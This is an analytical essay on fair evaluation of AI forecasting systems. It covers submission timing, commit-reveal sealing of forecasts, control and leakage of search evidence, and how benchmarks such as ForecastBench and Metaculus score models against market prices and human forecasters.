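Forecasting a day later gives a model an advantage about as large as the gap between first and third place in the first ForecastBench ranking of models. An hour's difference is negligible unless a scheduled data release falls within that hour.

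The 2 percent is an assumption, and probably too high for ForecastBench's market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared market prices from two dates ten days apart on 3,175 of these questions. The later prices had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the earlier ones 0.0843. If all of that improvement came from news that settled questions of average difficulty, the news settled 9 percent of the questions in ten days, or slightly less than 1 percent a day. The rate must be higher for questions with only a week left, since nearly all of them will be settled within that week.

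Dropping questions whose answers were public by the deadline removes the largest of these gains, but not the smaller ones from partial news.

### Schedules in use

ForecastBench runs a round every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that teams can download the 500 questions at midnight UTC on the due date and must upload their forecasts to a private folder by 23:59:59 UTC that day. The organisers publish the forecasts a day later, so no team can copy a rival's before the deadline. However, one team can still run its model almost a day later than another.

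The human forecasters in the original study had the same deadline, but Karger and colleagues opened their survey ten days before it. Someone who answered on the first day and never returned missed ten days of news that the models could read. If people answered at a steady rate and never updated, decisive news would have come out on an average of 9 percent of their questions between their answer and the deadline, at the assumed rate of 2 percent a day.

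It is unclear how much of this happened. Good Judgment says the superforecasters worked "with minimal updating". Dominus dates the forecasts of all 39 superforecasters to 21 July 2024, but that may just be the due date of their round. A log of when each person last revised each answer would show how much they updated, and the Forecasting Research Institute could keep one in the new superforecaster round it planned for autumn 2026.

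Metaculus has shortened the window for its bots over time.

| Season | Time for bots | Time for human forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 24 hours | Usually 1 to 3 days |
| January to March 2025 | 1 hour | 2 days for professionals, 3 to 7 days for the public |
| January to April 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3 days for professionals |

In the first season, Metaculus counted only the forecast standing at the end of the 24 hours. Developers could start their bots by hand but could not enter forecasts by hand. In early 2025, ten questions appeared together at a random hour each weekday and closed at the end of that hour (Wilson and Bash, 2025, *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*). By spring 2026, Metaculus was releasing one question every two hours, day and night, and closing it after 90 minutes. At the assumed rate, decisive news would arrive for about 0.13 percent of questions in that time.

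Questions can therefore have different deadlines, as long as every entrant has the same deadline for each question. Staggering the deadlines also means that an outage at a search service, or one dramatic piece of news, affects only a few questions.

When Metaculus copies a question from one of its public tournaments, it closes the bots' version before revealing the crowd's forecast, so the bots cannot copy that forecast. This works only if no other site shows a good probability for the same event, so Metaculus looked for questions where one would be hard to find. It also proposed giving a question half weight the second time it appears and a third of the weight the third time, partly because forecasters can by then see others' earlier forecasts.

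FutureX, a live test for AI agents, takes submissions every Wednesday, according to Wei and colleagues. Weekly rounds produce results quickly, so *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* could average three from September 2026 alone. But more rounds do not cancel out a timing advantage if the same entrant always runs last.

FutureWorld is a similar test with 50 new questions a day. On it, Milkyway, which returns to each question, beat the best system that answers only once by 2.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the experiment described earlier, Milkyway's version without memory gained as much as 7.8 points just by answering three days later. The 2.8-point lead is therefore hard to interpret unless both systems gave their final answers at about the same time.

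### Metaculus's bots against its professionals

Metaculus runs one of the better-controlled comparisons of bots with people, because both groups answer the same questions within a few days of each other. It pays ten professional forecasters with strong records and combines their forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It combines the forecasts of ten bots in the same way. It chooses the bots by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer, because choosing them on the shared questions would favour bots that had been lucky.

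For a question that resolves "yes", the bots' head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative average means that the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
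| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically assigned about 18 percent less probability to the correct outcome than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1 percent, too small across 99 questions for Metaculus to tell which team was better.

The schedule gave the bots a possible advantage in that last season. They answered in the final 90 minutes of the professionals' three days, so a professional who had not updated since the first day was working from older news. Suppose the professionals say 0.65, news then settles the question, and the bots say 0.99 for the right answer. If the 0.65 was well calibrated, the bots gain an average of

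0.65 × 100 ln(0.99/0.65) + 0.35 × 100 ln(0.99/0.35) ≈ 64 points

on each such question. If the professionals' forecasts were one day old and news settled 2 percent of questions in that day, the bots would gain about 1.3 points overall. That is as large as the whole difference between the teams, so on equal information the professionals' lead could have been about twice as big.

The same calculation shows that timing cannot explain most of the bots' progress. They improved by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but three days of news would have been worth less than 4 points at the assumed rate, even if every professional had answered at the start and never updated.

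The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions in spring 2026, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Fresher news would produce a few large wins, but better numeric forecasts could also explain them, since the bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the rest. Checking when the bots searched on the questions they won by the most would help separate the two explanations.

Nine of the ten professionals also outscored every bot individually. That comparison is less fair, because the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while each bot worked alone. Good Judgment argues that discussion is essential to how superforecasters work, and a rule that hides every forecast from everyone would prevent it. A test that compares teams needs to hide each team's forecasts only from the other team.

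A smaller comparison, in early 2025, was between bots and the public. The combined forecast of participants in Metaculus's main public tournament beat the bots by 4.8 points, but Wilson and Bash had only 27 shared questions and could not calculate a reliable interval for the difference.

### Sealing forecasts with commit-reveal

On ForecastBench and Metaculus, entrants have to trust the organiser not to leak, change or lose their forecasts. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a test that replaces most of this trust with a commit-reveal procedure on a public blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly edit.

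1. A round opens with about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, the same for every AI agent.
2. The agent chooses its probabilities and generates a long random secret, called a salt.
3. It runs the round number, the probabilities and the salt through a hash function, which turns them into a short fingerprint. Working back from the fingerprint to the probabilities is not practical.
4. The agent commits by recording the fingerprint on the blockchain before the deadline.
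5. After the deadline, the test stores Polymarket's prices from that moment for comparison, and the agent reveals its probabilities and salt.
6. A program on the blockchain recalculates the fingerprint, rejects the forecast if it does not match, and computes the score once the markets have resolved.

The salt is necessary because probabilities are easy to guess. Foresight Arena records them in hundredths of a percent, so a single forecast has only 10,001 possible values. Without a salt, a rival could calculate the fingerprint of every value and see which one matched.

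This procedure stops entrants from reading one another's forecasts before the deadline and from changing their own afterwards. It also stops an organiser from quietly dropping an embarrassing result. But a fingerprint shows only that a forecast existed by a certain time, not when the agent searched or what it read. An agent that finds the answer a minute before the deadline can still seal a forecast of 0.99.

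Foresight Arena's example agent waits until less than 600 seconds remain before the deadline to start its research, so that its information is as fresh as possible. It can also look up recent Polymarket prices, which sealing the forecasts does not hide.

Commit-reveal has other gaps that an organiser should close:

- **Missing reveals.** If an outcome becomes known before the reveal period ends, an agent with a bad forecast can choose not to reveal it. The test should give a missing reveal a poor score, or end the reveal period before any outcome is likely.
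- **Copied fingerprints.** The fingerprint that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov define does not include the agent's identity. Unless the program rejects duplicates, a rival could record the same fingerprint, wait for the first agent to reveal, and then submit the same probabilities and salt. Including the agent's address in the fingerprint would prevent this.
- **Multiple entries.** Anyone can register, so a developer could enter twenty versions of one agent and advertise the one that did best.

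Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's scores come from a simulation, so they are not evidence of how real entrants time their searches. If entrants already trust the organiser, a blockchain adds little, because private folders like ForecastBench's hide forecasts just as well. Entrants who want more protection can email the organiser fingerprints of their forecasts, and the organiser can publish the full list at the deadline.

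### The incentive to wait

A single deadline gives entrants a reason to answer as late as possible. Suppose a forecaster now believes the probability is p, and will believe p′ after reading the news that arrives before the deadline. If both beliefs are well calibrated, waiting improves the expected Brier score by

p(1 − p) − E[p′(1 − p′)] = Var(p′)

where Var(p′) is the variance of the later belief as seen from now. If a forecast of 0.65 is equally likely to move to 0.55 or 0.75, for example, waiting is worth 0.01. Since a variance cannot be negative, waiting never makes the expected score worse.

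Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels studied similar behaviour in online auctions in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (2002). They compared eBay, where auctions ended at a fixed time, with Amazon, where a late bid extended the auction. Late bidding was much more common on eBay. Waiting there helped bidders avoid a bidding war and let experts hide their knowledge, since others could infer from an expert's early bid that an antique was genuine. However, a last-second bid might not arrive in time.

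Hiding forecasts removes the experts' reason for waiting, because rivals cannot learn from an early forecast. But forecasters still benefit from waiting for fresher news, and Amazon's solution of extending the deadline would increase that benefit by giving everyone more time to read the news.

Late forecasts can also fail to arrive. In spring 2026, Metaculus's own bots missed an average of 20 of 327 questions, partly because of outages and badly formatted answers. ForecastBench fills in a missing forecast with 0.5, according to Dominus, and excludes models that answer less than 95 percent of the questions. The simplest protection is to let entrants submit early and replace their forecasts until the deadline. Foresight Arena's submission service accepts only one commitment from each agent per round, so an agent cannot submit an early backup.

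Waiting doesn't harm the comparison if every entrant can do it, because two bots that both run in the last ten minutes have practically the same news. It becomes a problem when an entrant can't wait, such as a system that needs six hours to research 500 questions or a person whose deadline falls at four in the morning.

### Reducing the advantage of answering last

One remedy is for the organiser to announce that forecasts will count as they stand at a randomly drawn, unknown moment in the final 24 hours. A bot that submits only in the last ten minutes would then miss the cutoff 99.3 percent of the time, so every entrant has to answer early and keep its forecast current.

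However, this favours entrants who can pay for frequent runs. A bot that runs once at the start will be 12 hours out of date on average, and decisive news will have come out since then on about 1 percent of its questions. A bot that runs every hour will be only half an hour out of date, but on a 500-question test it must produce 12,000 forecasts instead of 500. The organiser must also draw the time in advance and publish its fingerprint, or entrants may suspect that the choice favoured someone.

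Metaculus's random hour in early 2025 required fewer runs. The bots did not know when the questions would appear, but each bot had to run only once after they did, and all of them ran within the same hour. However, every system has to be ready at any time of day, which suits automated bots much better than people.

The organiser can also run the models itself, as Metaculus does with its own bots. This lets the organiser control when each model starts and keep trustworthy logs, whereas an outside team could get its own logs wrong or falsify them. But the organiser has to pay for every run, and a model may forecast worse with a simple shared prompt like Metaculus's than it would in a better system.

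Companies may also refuse to hand over a system they sell. As a compromise, the organiser could send each company's system the questions at a set moment and require an answer within an hour. The company would keep its code, and the organiser would know that no research on those questions continued beyond that hour. However, the organiser would not know what the system had read or whether a person had helped.

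The third remedy is to set an evidence cutoff before the forecast deadline. For example, entrants could have until noon on Thursday to answer but be allowed to use only information published by noon on Wednesday. A slow system then has a full day to work without missing any news that a faster one can use. The drawback is that the forecasts leave out a day of news that a real user would want included.

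The cutoff is also hard to enforce when entrants run their own searches. Entrants who ignore it gain an advantage over those who obey it, and even those who try to obey it can retrieve a newer page if their date filter fails. At the assumed rate, a one-day gap between the cutoff and the deadline puts 2 percent of questions at risk, compared with about 0.17 percent for a two-hour gap. The gap should therefore be no longer than the slowest serious entrant needs, and a long one makes sense only if the organiser controls the search tool.

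A window of an hour or two works best for most tests of automated systems. It requires one run from each entrant and does not depend on anyone obeying a rule about dates. A test with hundreds of questions can release them in smaller groups, as Metaculus does, so slower systems have time to finish each group.

Human forecasters need longer than an hour to research a question, and they cannot forget news they read after an evidence cutoff. An organiser can give them several days and then ask them to confirm or change every forecast during the bots' window. The organiser would have to pay them for another session and would lose some who are asleep or at work, so this may be practical only for a sample of the questions.

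## Controlling the evidence that models can search

Models that run in the same hour have the same news available, but their search services may return different parts of it. One service may return a local newspaper's report that another leaves out. To learn why one model beat another, an organiser has to control what evidence the models can search as well as when they run.

### Four ways to supply evidence

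The simplest arrangement is to let each model search without restrictions. This tests the whole forecasting task, from choosing queries to weighing the results, but the score does not show which part a model did well.

A second option is to give every model the same set of evidence. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prophet Arena, a live test based on prediction-market questions, does this. Tao and colleagues built ForecastGym, a test that records search results while questions are open and replays them to the models after the answers are known.

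The remaining option is a frozen archive, a fixed collection of old pages that models can search. The company FutureSearch uses one in Bench to the Future, as do Goel, Chandak and colleagues in *FUTURESIM* (2026).

| Arrangement | What it equalises | Skill it stops measuring | Leaks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | Only the time of the forecast | None | Answers already public, current market prices |
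| Shared dossier (Prophet Arena) | All the documents | Searching | Any answer or price in the dossier |
| Recorded search (ForecastGym) | The documents and the order in which they arrive | Choosing queries and opening pages | Answers already public when recorded, outcomes in newer models' training data |
| Frozen archive (Bench to the Future, FutureSim) | The collection of documents | Finding anything outside the archive | Outcomes in newer models' training data, present-day rankings if a live search engine orders the pages |

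### One dossier for every model

In Prophet Arena, GPT-4o searches the web for each event and compiles a dossier of the titles, snippets, dates and URLs of recent reports, along with the latest market prices and trading volumes. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 events. The five they highlight had Brier scores between 0.184 and 0.219. Because the models share the same dossiers, none of that difference can come from one model having found better pages.

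As in any fixed-evidence test, no model can make up for a report that GPT-4o's searches missed. The prices also make the scores harder to interpret, because a model can do well just by staying close to them. On a sample of 100 events, models did best with both news and prices and worst with neither. An organiser who wants independent forecasts should leave prices out of the dossier.

Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts made in the last three hours before an event resolves, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning. However, one event can contain several yes-or-no markets, and they count the event as resolved only when the last market resolves. One of their example events is about whom President Trump will officially meet in 2025. A meeting in February would settle the market on that person ten months before the event resolves, and a dossier compiled in June could report that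 meeting. An organiser should therefore apply the cutoff to each market separately.

### How ForecastGym records and replays searches

Tao and colleagues write a forecast as

p_t = f(q, E_t, M_{t−1})

where q is the question, f is the model, E_t is the evidence that one search service returned at time t, and M_{t−1} is what the forecaster remembers from earlier. In an ordinary live test, the model, the evidence and the memory can all differ between entrants. ForecastGym changes one of them and keeps the other two the same.

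1. Every two days, a language model writes up to four queries for each open question. They look for the source that will settle it, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons why the likely outcome might not occur.
2. Four commercial search services, Serper, Tavily, Exa and Parallel, run the same queries. If one service's results leave a gap, the language model can send it up to two more.
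3. The system saves each result with its service, query and retrieval time. The results for one question at one time make up an evidence state.
4. After the outcomes are known, each forecasting model reads one service's results offline, in the order they arrived, and gives a probability at every state. It keeps its previous forecast, its reasons and a page of short notes.

During the replay, the system hides results that show the question's market price or are dated after the state. It also merges near-duplicates so that copies of one story do not look like separate pieces of evidence.

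The first batch opened on 14 September 2026 and ran for two weeks. It has 150 questions, 614 evidence states (two to seven per question) and about 131,500 search results. One question was cancelled and five were still unsettled at scoring time, which left 144.

A page that a service returned on 20 September was public that day, whatever date the page shows. The recording also preserves the order in which the service ranked its results. It excludes anything published later, but it can still contain answers that were already public, as the earlier check of 60 questions showed.

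The drawback of recorded evidence is that models cannot search for themselves. They cannot run another query to fill a gap or open a page to read the rest, and testing a new search strategy requires a new live recording. Recordings also go out of date as tests, because later models may have learned the outcomes in training. Tao and colleagues left GPT-6.1 Sol out of their ranking for this reason, although its score of 0.266 without any evidence did not suggest that it knew the answers.

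Replays work well for testing memory because the model gets the same results in every run. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.228 across all states with its notes and 0.237 with no memory, a small but statistically significant difference. Its forecasts also moved less between states with notes, by an average of 0.045 instead of 0.084.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. Before the Norwegian central bank raised rates in September, all four models kept writing in their notes that inflation was softening, and their forecast probabilities of a rate rise drifted down while the market's went up.

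### Changing the search service

Tao and colleagues measured the effect of the search service by running Gemini 3.8 Flash on each service's results in turn. They counted a result as relevant if its title and snippet contained at least a third of the question's main words.

| Search service | Relevant results | Price per 1,000 requests | Gemini's Brier score at the last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 56% | $5 | 0.212 |
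| Exa | 51% | $15 | 0.213 |
| Tavily | 66% | $16 | 0.218 |
| Serper | 42% | $1 | 0.255 |

The best and worst search services were 0.043 apart, while the four models in the main ranking, all using Tavily's results, were only 0.027 apart. In a free-search test, an entrant could therefore gain more by switching services than by switching models.

Each figure depends heavily on one poor performer. Without Serper, the services are within 0.006 of one another, and without Claude Sonnet 5, the models are within 0.003. The result is good evidence that a bad search service hurts performance, but it is little help in choosing between good ones.

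Serper may also have done worse partly because of the format of its results. It returns Google's ranked list, while Tavily and Parallel return page content or longer excerpts, and the models could not open the pages. A system that reads whole pages might do much better with Serper than Gemini did here.

The choice of search service can also change the ranking. When all four models forecast from Exa's results instead of Tavily's, their new order had no correlation with the old one. Four models are too few to show that this happens regularly, and three of them were almost tied with Tavily. All four scored better with Exa, but only Claude Sonnet 5 improved by a statistically significant amount, which brought it close to the rest. The Tavily ranking alone would have made Sonnet 5 look like a weaker forecaster, but most of that weakness disappeared with different evidence.

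### Missed information and misread information

Because ForecastGym saves everything the four services returned, Tao and colleagues could check whether a poor forecast came from missing evidence or from misreading it. They looked at the 111 states, 19 percent of those scored, in which the models' Brier score was worse than the market's by more than 0.1. The models did worse than the market on average across all scored states, but slightly better when these 111 are excluded.

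An AI judge that knew the outcomes looked for a fact that would have improved each forecast. It searched the evidence the model had read, then the results hidden because they showed the market price, the other services' results, and finally results found later but dated earlier. If the model had read the fact, the judge counted the case as misreading, as with the Panama Canal's limits on transits. Otherwise, the fact might have been public but not retrieved, or available only in places such as sales trackers and data dashboards. In some cases, nothing public pointed to the outcome.

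Missed public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Usually, either another service had returned the missing fact or nobody had searched for it. This suggests better searching would help these models more than better reasoning from the same pages.

The estimate is rough, however. The 111 states come from only 49 questions, so one missed fact can count several times. The judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under test. It was also given each event's outcome, so it could easily pick a page that seems decisive in hindsight but would have looked like one of many conflicting signals at the time. The order of its search creates an opposite bias towards misreading, because a fact that appears both in the model's evidence and elsewhere counts as misread. A fairer check would show people the supposedly missed page without the outcome and ask how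 much it should have changed the forecast.

### Searching a frozen archive

A frozen archive lets models choose their own queries without reaching the live web. FutureSim's archive contains 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources, published between January 2023 and March 2026. The test replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. Models forecast 330 events, search articles published up to the simulated date, and decide when to move to the next day.

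Goel and colleagues used several measures to keep out later information. Each article is a copy saved when it was collected, so later edits do not appear. The models run in an isolated environment with no web access, and the search tool rejects any date beyond the simulated one. The model that ranks the search results finished training in mid-2025, so knowledge of later events could not affect its rankings.

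Search skill still matters in this setting. When GPT-5.5 forecast each question one day before it resolved and could search without limit, its top answer was right 31.2 percent of the time, about twice as often as when it received the results of a single query. Giving every model the same dossier would hide that difference.

The archive contains news articles but not social media posts, which may be why GPT-5.5's forecasts for Nepal's next prime minister lagged slightly behind Polymarket's prices. Its limits also mean that the test doesn't measure how well a model finds official databases or reads live dashboards.

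Questions written from later news may also have answers that were already evident before the simulation starts. One candidate question asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a measles meeting in April 2026. The official notice came out in January, but according to GPT-5.5 with web search, public evidence had already pointed to Mexico in November 2025, before the simulation began. Goel and colleagues discarded the question.

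Even if a test freezes its pages, later information can leak in when a live search engine ranks them. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* describes this problem in Bench to the Future, which returns only stored pages but orders them with present-day Google results. Suppose five candidates had similar coverage before an election. If Google now ranks old profiles of the winner first, a model may see more about that candidate than about the others, even though every page it reads predates the vote.

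### Why date filters fail

It is tempting to skip the recording or archive and search the present-day web with a date filter. Let S(Q, W_t) be the results of queries Q on the web as it was at time t. A filtered search at a later time T returns

{d ∈ S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t}

A date filter searches today's web and keeps pages that carry an old enough date. It may drop a useful page because the page has no date, and only 36.8 percent of the documents in ForecastGym have one. It may also keep a page with an old date and new contents, such as a match preview that the publisher later replaced with the final score.

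*Temporal Leakage* measured the problem on resolved Metaculus questions. The researchers wrote 10 to 20 queries for each question, set the date filter to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages. An AI judge then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
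| Questions with at least one page that strongly pointed to the outcome | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Human reviewers labelled 134 of the pages, and the judge gave the same rating to 76 percent of them. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings, so the judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the overall result.

The researchers found four ways in which later information gets past the filter:

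- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Sidebars.** A 2016 article on North Korea displayed a link to a story about a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave its last update as 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether one would begin by 2024.

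Missing events are especially hard to filter out, because no sentence on the page gives the answer.

The researchers then gave a model different sets of the Google pages for 93 questions from 2025. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as the 0.244 it scored with no pages at all. With the pages that revealed or strongly pointed to the outcome, it scored 0.108. This shows how much leaked pages can help, but it overstates the effect on an ordinary test, because every one of the 93 questions had a page that revealed the answer. If only 41 percent of questions gained as much and the rest gained nothing, the average score would improve by

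0.41 × (0.242 − 0.108) ≈ 0.055

which is still twice the spread between the models in ForecastGym.

About 46 percent of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27 percent for 2025, probably because publishers had had longer to update the older questions' pages. But a recent cutoff does not prevent leaks either. Tao and colleagues repeated two searches for each of 60 settled questions within weeks of recording their live results.

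| Search service | Questions revealed without a date filter | Questions revealed with a date filter | Gemini's Brier score with filtered results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

With the results recorded live from Tavily, Gemini scored 0.224 on the same questions. Exa's filter removed every result Exa had dated after the cutoff, but 61 percent of the remaining results had no date. Serper still returned some results with dates after the cutoff, and Tavily supplied no dates to check. Most of the leaked pages were final scores, company earnings and lists of product changes.

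Even if a live test's evidence cutoff and forecast deadline are only one day apart, coverage of a match can change in that time from a preview to a report of the result.

### Using another model as a filter

A more careful filter checks the text of each result as well as its date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) places a language model between the forecaster and the live web. This model receives the question, the cutoff and the true answer, and blocks any search result or opened page that gives away the answer or carries a date after the cutoff.

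On 61 resolved questions, the filter lowered five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. One question asked for Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026. Without the filter, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs because a page of historical prices had an old address but current contents. With the filter, its answers ranged from $250.90 to $252.40.

Chai and colleagues also checked 300 of the filter's decisions against labels assigned without knowledge of those decisions. Among search results, the filter missed 2 of 26 leaks and wrongly blocked 4 of 124 safe cases. Among full pages, it caught all 41 leaks but wrongly blocked 14 of 109 safe pages. With only 41 leaks tested, the true miss rate for pages could be as high as about 7 percent.

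Giving the filter the true answer creates a new bias. Two days before the Oscar nominations, *Variety* predicted that the film *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. The filter blocked the article because the prediction was correct, although a forecaster should have been able to use it. An article from the same day with the wrong prediction would probably have passed. The remaining evidence may therefore point away from the truth more often than the original evidence did. The filter also replaces each blocked page with an "access restricted" message, so a capable model could get clues from which pages are blocked.

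Scores with the filter had a correlation of 0.92 with live FutureX scores, but that figure is based on 11 runs from only five systems. The correlation could also be high despite some leakage, as long as the leakage helped all the systems by a similar amount.

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias by giving the filter only the cutoff and the search result, without the question or the answer. The filter removes any result that mentions an event after the cutoff, as well as any result it is uncertain about.

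One study compared four models on 300 resolved questions under three conditions: no search, search with only a date limit, and search with both a date limit and a filter. Searching with both raised scores by 11 to 19 points out of 100 over no search. With only the date limit, scores were another 13 to 16 points higher. Even the smallest of those extra gains is larger than the 11-point range across all 27 model configurations in the study's main test.

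Some of the extra gain came from legitimate evidence that the filter removed, rather than from leaked answers. The filter kept only 40 to 43 percent of the search results, and it removed schedules and predictions about future events along with real leaks. It also made plain mistakes, such as rejecting a page from September 2025 as later than a cutoff in April 2026.

Ma and colleagues checked the filter by having another model examine 10,000 results that had passed it. The model flagged 137, or 1.37 percent, as containing facts from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had not flagged.

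That rate is per search result, and a forecaster reads several. Each attempt could retrieve up to 20 results, of which the filter would keep about eight. If leaks were spread evenly and independently, the chance of seeing at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0137)^8 ≈ 10%

A leakage rate of about 1 percent per search result can affect a much larger share of forecasts, though many of the leaks would not reveal the answer and they probably cluster on certain questions.

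The filter also fails when a question's answer is published before its recorded resolution date. Ma and colleagues set the cutoff at the day before that date. For a question about a race in Monaco, a report of the race came out on the last permitted day, so a correctly dated page contained the answer.

An organiser of a live test can avoid most of these problems by saving search results at the evidence cutoff instead of reconstructing them later. ForecastGym's 14,377 search requests cost only about $130. To still test some search skill, the organiser could collect each model's queries just before the cutoff, run them all at that moment, and return the saved results, but the models could not run follow-up searches based on what they found.

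## Comparing forecasts with prices and human forecasts of the same moment

Saving search results at the cutoff makes comparisons between models fair, but most live tests also compare the models with a market price or human forecasters. If the price or human forecasts are older than the models' evidence, the models get credit for the extra news, and if they are newer, the models lose points for missing news they could not have seen. When a question has a market price on both the date of the evidence and the date of the comparison forecast, a short calculation gives the size of this distortion.

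### What fresher information is worth

Suppose a contract's price is p0 today and p1 ten days later, and the outcome o is 1 or 0. Assume that the later price is well calibrated, so that among questions with the same two prices, the event happens in a share p1 of cases. The old price's error is (p0 − p1) + (p1 − o), and squaring it gives

(p0 − o)² = (p0 − p1)² + 2(p0 − p1)(p1 − o) + (p1 − o)²

For questions with the same two prices, p0 − p1 is constant and p1 − o averages zero, so the middle term averages zero too. What remains is

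(average score of p0) − (average score of p1) = average of (p1 − p0)²

If a price moves from 0.40 to 0.60, for example, the old price has an expected Brier score of 0.28 and the new one 0.24. The gain is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 change in price, and a fall of the same size would give the same gain. If the old price is also well calibrated, the average squared change equals the variance used above to measure the value of waiting for a deadline.

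The market's score improved from 0.0843 to 0.0767 over the ten days between the two ForecastBench prices that Dominus compared. We would expect this gain of 0.0076 if every price moved by about 9 percentage points, since √0.0076 is 0.087. Real moves are much less even. We would expect almost the same gain if 3 percent of the prices moved by 50 points and the rest did not move (0.03 × 0.5² = 0.0075).

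The formula assumes calibration, which holds only roughly. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but some high-stakes areas showed systematic bias. An organiser who has both sets of prices can check the assumption by calculating the average squared move between them. If it is much larger than the gain in score, part of the movement was noise.

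A gain of 0.0076 is large compared with the differences at the top of the ranking. On market questions in August 2026, Cassi AI's best entry led the superforecasters by 0.0047 after adjustment for difficulty. If the gain from news builds up evenly over the ten days, about six days of news would produce a gain equal to that lead.

### How ForecastBench scores market questions

Entrants join ForecastBench at different times and answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that the institute therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own error. Dominus worked through the benchmark's public code and sets out the calculation for the main ranking:

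1. Take the squared error of the entrant's forecast.
2. Subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due.
3. Average the result over the entrant's resolved market questions. A negative average means that the entrant beat the market.
4. Add C, the market's average squared error over all the questions in the pool. On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769.
5. Convert the total to an index, 100 × (1 − √total).

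The superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Adding C gives 0.0596, whose square root is 0.244, so their index is 75.6.

The same steps give the score an entrant would get by copying a price. Copying the price on the due date gives an adjusted score of exactly zero and an index of 72.3. The price in the forecasters' instructions is ten days older, so copying it worsens the adjusted score by 0.0076 and gives an index of 70.9. Dominus calls these the copier lines.

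| Forecast | Adjusted score (lower is better) | Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best entry | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price shown ten days earlier | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

### How many entrants beat the price

Dominus tested the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions by resampling each one's questions 2,000 times. After correction for multiple tests, 442 entrants were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's entry and the superforecasters were significantly better. Chance alone could produce both results, because about 90 entrants were not clearly worse than the market, and the uncorrected test would wrongly show about 2.5 percent of them to be better.

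The test compared entrants with the price on the due date, which is zero on the adjusted scale. That price is ten days newer than the one in the instructions, so the post is not quite right to describe the 442 as worse than the price they were given. Against the older price, every entrant would score about 0.0076 better on average, so fewer than 442 would be significantly worse.

In the public ranking, whether 35 of the 273 entries beat the market depends on which day's price the organiser picks. The ranking has 204 entries at or below the copier line for the shown price, and 239 at or below the line for the due-date price.

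The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price because entrants in the main ranking have tools. That price is a fair benchmark for a system that searches on the due date, since the system can find that day's news and often the price itself. It is too strict for a model without search or a person who answered a week earlier.

Dominus also argues that the results for Cassi and the superforecasters need no correction, because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is a good argument in the superforecasters' case, because they were the human comparison from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system after it had come top on largely the same forecasts. Testing a leader on the data that made it the leader still favours a lucky entrant.

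The analysis is an individual's forum post, so it needs checking against the institute's own account. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score measures difficulty and that the price shown is typically ten days old. Dominus recovered C separately from the institute's daily files and the published index, and the results agree. However, the count of 442 is Dominus's own, and the institute's posts contain no comparable figure.

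*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support for the general finding. It reports that on 76 market questions from ForecastBench's first round, the market price alone scored 0.096. The best overall language model in the original study did worse on them, at about 0.11, even though its prompt included the price. However, many of ForecastBench's entries are plain models that the institute runs itself, without news or search, so their failures are weak evidence about the best systems.

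### Copying a price and adding to it

Those plain models rely heavily on the price. In 30 runs on identical questions, the institute's own models had a median index of 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would score. With the price, their median was 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it exactly.

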